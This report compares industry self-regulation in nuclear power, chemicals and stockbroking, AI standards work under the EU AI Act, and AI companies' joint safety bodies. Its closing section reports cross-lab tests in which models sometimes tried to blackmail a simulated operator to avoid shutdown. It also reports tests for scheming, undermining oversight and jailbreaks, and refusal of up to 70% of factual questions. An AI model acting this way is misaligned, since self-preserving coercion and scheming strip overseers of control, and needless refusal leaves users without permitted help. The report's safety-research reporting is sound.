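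The chip consortia were also meant to make their members more competitive, so they are evidence that rivals can cooperate but little evidence about whether rivals can restrain themselves. SEMATECH's board expected shared manufacturing research to free money for product design, and its 1992 plan aimed to shorten the time between new generations of technology. If an AI consortium saved each developer $100 million on safety testing, the developers could spend it on larger training runs. Members could agree to spend the savings on more safety work, but someone would then have to check that they did, and SEMATECH never tried to control its members' spending.

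## When has an industry policed its own safety?

The US nuclear, chemical and securities industries have each run a self-regulatory organisation for decades to change how their members behave. The nuclear scheme seems the most successful, although nobody has cleanly separated its effect from that of government regulation. The best-known study of the chemical scheme found no benefit in its early years. The securities scheme can put a member out of business, but it missed two enormous frauds.

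### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and that the industry should set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, and every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since. INPO now has 22 members, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO itself wrote the part of the report about its own work.

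INPO visits each plant about every two years. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams of 15 to 20 people, some of them on loan from other utilities. They watch the staff at work, put the operators through simulated emergencies, and compare what they see with standards that INPO and the industry wrote together, which often go beyond what the law requires. The team privately gives the utility's chief executive a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The utility promises specific repairs, and the next team checks them. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, who take what they learn at other plants back to their own.

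INPO has no legal authority over its members. If a utility ignores it, INPO's chief executive can approach the utility's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, though by 2007 it had never needed to. Suspension would make insurance hard to get, because a utility-owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads INPO's reports, and the results affect what members pay.

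INPO can also turn to the regulator. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by 2000 it had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO has also put pressure on a utility's board. The NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the recovery plan to the board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

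Utilities put up with this because an accident at one plant can damage all of them. The standard history, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared risk and draws on well over 100 interviews. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, attributes the shared risk to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes every reactor owner help pay for a large accident at any plant. But in 1979 a utility could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident under that rule, so fear of public opposition and of much stricter regulation probably mattered more.

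Safe operation also saves money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites Jeff Place, an INPO executive, as saying that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO's annual budget is about $110 million, or about $1.2 million per reactor if divided evenly among the country's 95 reactors. The savings from preventing one shutdown would therefore cover a reactor's share for more than eight years.

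### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

In the early 1980s, a typical US nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. At the end of 2024, the median plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum, which is a slightly different measure from actual output. These are INPO's own figures. The NRC's separate assessment for 2025 put 90 of the 95 reactors in its top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

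Rees credits self-regulation with much of the transformation. But every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with, and several other things changed at the same time. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, owners closed some of the worst plants, and electricity markets began to reward plants for staying online. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked the sale of plants to competitive companies, and the mergers that followed, to a 10% rise in output. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Camacho cites attributed fewer shutdowns to INPO, but it relied on a model of the industry. Place himself gives the utilities most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

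The inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO and the NRC had both been visiting the plant for years. INPO blamed a weak safety culture, meaning that managers had not put safety first, and told every other plant to study the case.

INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly to its teams, but this can leave the public uninformed about safety problems. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC issued no public warning about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry in private. It found no sign that the NRC was using INPO's visits in place of its own inspections at the time.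 In 1982, however, the NRC had cut one type of inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

Camacho reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process far more intrusive than anything the NRC does, and has justified a plan for fewer government inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Meanwhile, many new reactor companies are staying away from INPO. Of nine taking part in a government pilot programme, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine said it was too early to commit to a system built around large reactors.

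### Chemical companies graded themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

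The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but let them decide what results to aim for. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but could choose by how much. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

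King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using the reports on toxic chemical releases that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned about a third of the factories.

The researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because a pound of one can do far more harm than a pound of another. They took the weights from the legal limits for reporting accidental spills. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry. If the prediction was 50 units and the factory emitted 65, it was 15 units dirtier than its peers. A firm's score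 was the average of these differences across its factories, and a falling score meant the firm was improving relative to the rest of the industry.

Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was statistically significant in the main analysis but disappeared when each firm was compared only with itself over time. That stricter comparison draws on little data because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement. It may not have caused their slower progress, because members may have reported their emissions more carefully or already made the cheapest reductions.

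The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have shielded poor performers from public pressure, which then fell on everyone else. They also point out that the companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve with advertising as well as cleaner factories.

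*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme between 1988 and 2001, even after allowing for firms' choice of whether to join. But the companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds, possibly because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, while a slow reduction in emissions goes largely unnoticed.

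The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded to criticism. By 2002, it had replaced the old codes with a single management system and required outside verification of a new security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Later in the decade, it required every member to have independent auditors certify the whole management system. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a government report that credits his research with a direct role in improving the programme.

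Certification makes it harder to join in name only, but it does not set an emissions limit, and a plant can pass an audit of its procedures while polluting more than its neighbours. The 2013 studies use data from before certification began, so they cannot show whether the auditors helped.

### Stockbrokers who can lose their living

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that polices US stockbroking firms. It took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that supervised the exchange's members. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association. In practice that means FINRA, so these firms cannot operate without being members.

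FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers advertise and what they may recommend to a customer. It submits each rule to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, which normally invites public comment and then approves or rejects it. FINRA's examiners visit firms and review their records, more often where they see greater risk, and its computers search trading data for signs of manipulation. If FINRA finds a violation, it can bring a case before a hearing panel. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

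FINRA imposes serious penalties. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. In 2016 FINRA expelled 24 firms and barred more than 500 people from the business. Expulsion matters most, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines, so a broker who leaves the industry can avoid paying them.

The law also limits a private body's use of such power. In 2024, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

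Critics say FINRA is too close to the industry, which funds it and holds some of its board seats. They point to Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, who each ran a multibillion-dollar fraud while owning a firm that FINRA or its predecessor examined. A committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings about Stanford years before his arrest. Madoff stole through an advisory business outside FINRA's authority, but the committee found that examiners had come across suspicious facts and not followed them up. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud, so government supervision did not make up for FINRA's failure.

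Individual brokers also often keep their jobs after misconduct, as about half did in one study of US financial advisers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, whereas nobody outside the industry can study INPO's ratings in this way. As with INPO, compulsory membership leaves no similar group of non-members for comparison, so it is hard to say how much misconduct FINRA prevents.

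### What the schemes that worked had in common

The three schemes differ in what members have to fear and who checks on them.

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared fate** | Strong: one accident could threaten every plant. | Moderate: the public blamed the whole industry for Bhopal. | Weak: a cheated customer can go to another broker. |
| **Penalty** | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, possible suspension | Expulsion on paper, never used | Fines, and expulsion that ends the business |
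| **Who checks** | INPO staff and people from other utilities | The company itself | FINRA's examiners |
| **Regulator behind it** | The NRC inspects the same plants and can close them. | The government regulated emissions but did not enforce the codes. | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties. |

Responsible Care's members had a shared fate but little else to make them comply, so a common fear of bad publicity is not enough for an industry to police itself. FINRA's example suggests that strong penalties can partly replace a shared fate. As in the inspection example from the first section, detecting breaches deters them only if penalties follow.

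King and Lenox conclude that penalties may have to come from "informed outsiders", people who are independent enough to be fair and close enough to know what is happening. INPO's visiting teams are informed but not really outsiders, and the NRC provides the independence. Three schemes in three very different industries are too few to show that all four conditions are necessary.

A body that also lobbies for its industry will struggle to police it. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, a presidential commission recommended both better government oversight and self-policing by oil companies. According to Petroleum News, the commission warned that the American Petroleum Institute's lobbying compromised its role in setting safety standards. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does no lobbying for nuclear power. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* doubted how much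 of INPO's model would transfer, because the oil industry was more fragmented, used more varied technology and had more secrets to protect from competitors.

### Would it work for frontier AI?

Frontier AI has fewer companies than the nuclear industry had, which makes it easier to gather them all and to notice what each is doing. It also makes expulsion awkward, since a body of five or six developers would lose much of its coverage by expelling one. Nuclear utilities in 1979 mostly served their own territories, so an engineer from one could inspect another without the two competing for customers. AI developers compete directly and would be reluctant to admit a rival's engineers, so third-party evaluators would have to do most of the inspecting.

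How much one AI developer's accident hurts the others depends on how governments and customers respond. If a government restricts every frontier model, each developer has a reason to worry about the most careless one. If customers switch to a competitor instead, the other developers gain. Developers abroad may also escape the new restrictions. A more reliable model sells better, as a more reliable reactor does, but a test for rare and catastrophic behaviour may bring in no extra revenue.

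Rapid change in AI makes it hard to schedule inspections and set standards. A developer that released a new model every three months would release eight between visits on INPO's two-year cycle. INPO now monitors plant data continuously between visits, and an AI body would need something similar, with access to models before release. INPO could draw on years of experience running reactors to define good practice. Nobody has comparable experience controlling highly capable AI, so an AI body might certify that procedures exist, as Responsible Care did, without knowing whether they work.

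The largest gap may be that AI developers don't need a licence. An expelled stockbroking firm has to stop trading with the public, and a nuclear plant that lost its insurance could not easily keep running. No US law requires a licence to train a frontier model, so a developer could leave a self-regulatory body and carry on. Any self-regulatory scheme, including the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, therefore needs some other penalty. Governments and large companies could refuse to buy from developers that fail an inspection, or insurers could charge them more. Insurers would have less influence than they do in nuclear power unless the law made developers liable for large losses and required them to be insured.

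Congress could also make membership in the industry body compulsory, as it did for stockbrokers. A government agency would then have to approve the body's rules, hear appeals and employ enough specialists to notice when the body was wrong. The agency would have to keep up its own inspections even when the industry's record was good, which is when a government is most tempted to cut them.

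## What can technical standards bodies do for AI safety?

Standards bodies can write the rules that an industry needs to police itself, but they don't inspect anyone or punish breaches, so a standard changes behaviour only if customers, governments, courts or insurers insist on it. The European Union has gone furthest in giving AI standards legal weight, but the standards were not ready in time, and the EU postponed the part of its law that relied on them.

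### How a standard is made and gains force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. One of these bodies usually proposes a new standard. If enough countries support the project and offer experts, a working group writes a draft, and the committee's members comment on it until the group has settled most objections. All the national bodies then vote on a full draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A final vote follows if the draft still needs technical changes. The process commonly takes about three years.

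Technical standards are not binding in themselves. Some companies follow them because customers demand it, as car makers demand certified quality systems from their suppliers. Governments can also make a standard compulsory or accept it as a way to comply with the law. A judge deciding whether a company was negligent may ask whether it followed the usual standard, and an insurer may charge more if it did not. US fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s, because electrical fires cost them money.

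### Management, test and interface standards

A management standard describes how an organisation should run its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers who is responsible for AI, how the organisation assesses risks, what it records and how it corrects mistakes. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does these things, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. The certificate covers the management system, not the safety of any particular model.

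A test standard measures the model itself. MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and universities, released the AILuminate test in December 2024. It sends a chatbot about 12,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime and self-harm, and other AI models judge the answers. MLCommons keeps these prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them, and publishes a separate set for practice. Most grades depend on a comparison with a reference model. If the reference model gives unsafe answers to 240 prompts (2%), a chatbot with 120 to 360 unsafe answers gets "Good", and one with fewer than 120 gets "Very Good". "Excellent" requires fewer than 12 (0.1%), and no model tested at launch achieved it. Each prompt is a single message, so a good grade is weak evidence about how a model behaves when it works alone for hours with access to other software.

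Interface standards let separately built systems work together. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, gives AI models a common way to connect to other software. OpenAI and other rivals adopted it voluntarily, because a connector built for one model works with the others. Common formats can also help safety. In July 2026, ISO and IEC had 48 AI standards in development, including one on the data to include in reports of AI incidents (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). Such a standard could let investigators compare incidents at different companies.

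### How the EU ties standards to its AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers must manage risks and use suitable data, for example, but the Act leaves the technical methods open. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislators setting essential requirements and standards bodies filling in the details.

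The European Commission explained the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission sends a formal request to a European standards body. When the body delivers a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if it complies, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", so authorities treat them as meeting the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method meets those requirements.

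For AI, the European Commission sent its requests to CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose members are national standards organisations. They had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The first request came in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The Commission sent an amended request in 2025, when the work was already late.

One reason for the delay was that JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, because the two have fundamentally different aims and definitions of risk. The Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights, whereas under the standard an organisation may also manage AI risks to protect itself. A hiring system that unfairly rejects candidates, for example, might break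 the law while posing little commercial risk to its maker.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found fault with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. In October, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft approved in its public consultation could also skip the final vote, but comments from the consultation would then be addressed only in the next version. The two bodies aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

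That was too late for the original timetable, under which the high-risk duties would have begun in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission first proposed to start the duties only once standards and other support were in place. This would have given companies a reason to keep objecting to draft standards, because the delay could have postponed their duties until the proposal's backstop dates.

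Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says that delayed standards and late preparations by national authorities made the burden heavier than expected. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than planned.

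The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the furthest along. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) calls it the first standard to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says the presumption takes effect on 14 October 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the consultation dates for the draft risk management standard, and CEN's *prEN 18282* tracks the draft cybersecurity standard.

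| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in June 2026; presumption of conformity from 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German public consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent out for public consultation in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft out for comment in 2026 |
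| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency; human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; quality of datasets | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Tests of accuracy for computer vision | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Checking conformity with the Act | In development in July 2026 |

The German consultation on risk management left seven weeks to meet the end-of-2026 target.

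### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The JTC 21 standards concern particular uses of AI. Frontier models come under separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. No harmonised standard covered these duties, so the EU used a code of practice instead. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other participants. They finished in July 2025, just over nine months after work began.

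The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers of systemic-risk models who sign the safety chapter must write down how they will assess and limit risk. They must examine at least four dangers: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before release, they test the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report to the Commission's AI Office. They must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release, they must report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted.

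Each signatory must also decide who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without this rule, a company could appoint a head of safety who had no means of testing a model.

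Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the first list of signatories. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, although it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

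The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the EU market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the Office caught only one breach in ten, the expected fine would be at most €60 million, or 0.3% of turnover, so the threat of losing the European market may deter developers more.

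New channels may improve the chance of detecting violations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission has opened complaint and whistleblower tools and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its developer. A panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reported that the European Ombudsman is looking into possible gaps between the Act and the Code, including on the reporting of energy use.

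### The American consortium

The United States relied on voluntary guidance. In February 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as universities and civil society groups. Members signed cooperative research agreements and worked in groups on topics such as testing dangerous capabilities and managing the risks of generative AI.

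The consortium was meant to support guidance that NIST published under its own name. In 2024 NIST issued a profile of generative AI risks, a report on identifying AI-generated content, and draft guidance on preventing misuse of the most capable models, followed by a second draft of that guidance in January 2025. It is hard to tell how much of this came from consortium members, because NIST also consulted the public. Voluntary guidance can later gain legal force. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, offers a defence to some companies that discover their own violations and substantially follow the generative AI profile.

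The consortium's purpose changed after a new president took office in 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and added one to reducing ideological bias. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the consortium's parent institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it more on national security and American competitiveness. CAISI still works with industry on voluntary standards, but its most prominent publications have been its own staff's evaluations of models. NIST could redirect the consortium within two months of the inauguration because no law fixed its programme.

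### Do standards change safety practice?

Nobody appears to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001, AILuminate or the EU Code has made AI safer. Evidence from other industries is moderately encouraging. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared about 3,000 US industrial facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others. ISO 14001 certification requires outside audits, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked in its early years. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) found that certification to a workplace safety standard was associated with about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses. Facilities chose whether to seek certification, though, so some of these differences may exist because better-managed facilities were more likely to seek it. A reduction in the risk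 of a rare AI disaster would also be harder to measure than a reduction in emissions or injuries, because there is nothing to count until a disaster happens.

Standards bodies are easiest to criticize for being slow. JTC 21's first standard with legal effect under the AI Act came more than five years after the committee was founded, and ChatGPT did not exist when the committee began work. Defenders can answer that consensus takes time and makes companies more willing to follow the result. The Code of Practice suggests a compromise, in which a small group drafts interim rules quickly and a standard replaces them once practice has settled. If JTC 21's standards prove inadequate, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

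Critics also say that large companies dominate the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman about this and about secrecy, because the committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The Commission replied that standards need industry expertise and that, in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure may understate corporate influence, since independent consultants can have corporate clients.

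Numbers are also a poor guide to influence. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness, yet it complains in its slides (ETUC, 2026) that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part and that it cannot place an expert in each of the 34 national bodies that vote. It receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, including AI. Other outside groups have had more success. An association for small businesses chairs the working group responsible for the quality and risk management standards, and the consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The secrecy is harder to defend. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards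 for AI*, 2026).

The most important objection for frontier AI is that standards often regulate paperwork because nobody has a good test. DIN's *AI Risk Management* explains that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. Two companies could therefore choose different limits and both comply. In the draft's defence, one limit would not suit both a hiring tool and a medical device, and a fixed score on an unreliable test could give false confidence. A written limit also gives an inspector something to hold the company to. But a frontier developer has a commercial reason to set itself a loose limit, so someone independent needs the power to reject it.

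Standards bodies can turn established good practice into requirements, as they have begun to do for AI security. In January 2026 the European telecommunications standards body ETSI released EN 304 223, which combines established cybersecurity methods with defences against AI-specific attacks, such as tampering with training data. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to retirement (Help Net Security, *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, 2026). Researchers have no similarly proven method for telling whether a capable model is deceiving its testers. Until they have one, standards bodies, including the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, can require developers to look for deception and record what they find, but cannot set a pass mark that would show a model is safe.

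## What have the AI companies' joint bodies achieved?

AI companies have been setting up joint bodies since 2016. These bodies have produced guidance, research grants and a private channel for safety warnings, but none has a published power to inspect or fine its members. Two schemes from autumn 2026 would bring in outside auditors, but neither includes a penalty for companies that fail an audit.

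### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. The non-profit has more than 100 members, including companies, universities, campaign groups and news organisations. It started a public database of AI incidents in 2020, and in 2023 it published guidance on AI-generated media and on releasing large models.

Members are free to ignore the Partnership's guidance. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had seen no sign that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes. Its broad membership also makes the Partnership a poor place to discuss secrets, because a developer that finds a way around its own model's safeguards will not want to describe it to 100 organisations.

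### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks, according to HS Today's *Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies Make Voluntary Commitments to Manage the Risks*. Within a week, four of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic's announcement listed the Forum's aims as safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and academics, and using AI on social problems. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the Forum still had these six members in May 2026.

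The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit funded by its members. Applicants must show that they can build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a board of six, one from each company, most of whom work in policy or public affairs. None represents the public or a government. The Forum's staff and working groups publish papers on biological risks, cyber risks, model security and developers' policies for managing severe risks.

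The Forum also helped set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropists. The Fund pays outside researchers to study subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the testing of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The Meridian Institute, another non-profit, ran the Fund at first, and the Forum later took over. Independent researchers have few other ways to get industry funding without working for one company. But $10 million is little more than 1% of what SEMATECH's members paid into their chip consortium, so the Fund has done little to reduce the shortage of safety research.

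### What the companies tell each other

In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about the dangers of frontier models. They had made a similar promise to the White House 20 months earlier. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agreement covers three kinds of information:

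- flaws in a model, such as a "jailbreak", which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with a model;
- dangerous capabilities, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and acting without human control.

Suppose one developer discovers a jailbreak that gets its model to help with a biological weapon. The same prompt may work on other companies' models. The developer can send it to the other members through the Forum's secure system, so they can test it on their own models and block it. None of the companies has to tell the public or a government.

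Members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and safety research. The limits matter because a company could also use information about what a rival's unreleased model can do to plan its own products. The Forum has set up legal and technical procedures to protect trade secrets and keep the exchanges within antitrust law. Its published accounts do not describe how it would catch a member that used the information commercially.

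In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the shared information to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about subjects like biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

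Outsiders cannot check any of this, though it may all be true. Neither account gives the number of warnings or an example of a flaw that one member fixed because another reported it. Some secrecy is justified, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The Forum could still publish summary figures, such as how many warnings members sent and how quickly the others acted on them.

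The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from the reports that laws require. A company might keep a near miss to itself if telling a rival also obliged it to tell a regulator. INPO's confidentiality serves the same purpose, but the nuclear regulator also inspects plants itself.

The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership and to open channels to governments. So far the agreement leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer. An attacker whose jailbreak no longer works on the six companies' models can therefore try it on the others.

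### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The most open cooperation between rivals took place outside the Forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. Each company gave the other access through its normal programming interface and relaxed some external safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

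| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| **What it tested** | Flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation, and undermining of human oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, making up facts, and scheming |
| **Better results** | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. | The models were good at following the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones. |
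| **Worse results** | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated harmful requests. | The models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. |

Anthropic mostly used long, invented scenarios in which a model had tools and a chance to misbehave. It found that every model it tested, including its own, sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down. OpenAI tested how often models make up facts. Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few errors, while OpenAI's models answered more often and were wrong more often.

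These results are more useful than a company's report on itself because a rival has no reason to hide faults. It could gain from exaggerating them, but publishing both reports at once gave each company some protection against this. The comparison between the two companies' models was rough because each tester knew its own models better and had designed its tests around their weaknesses. The artificial scenarios may also be a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in real use.

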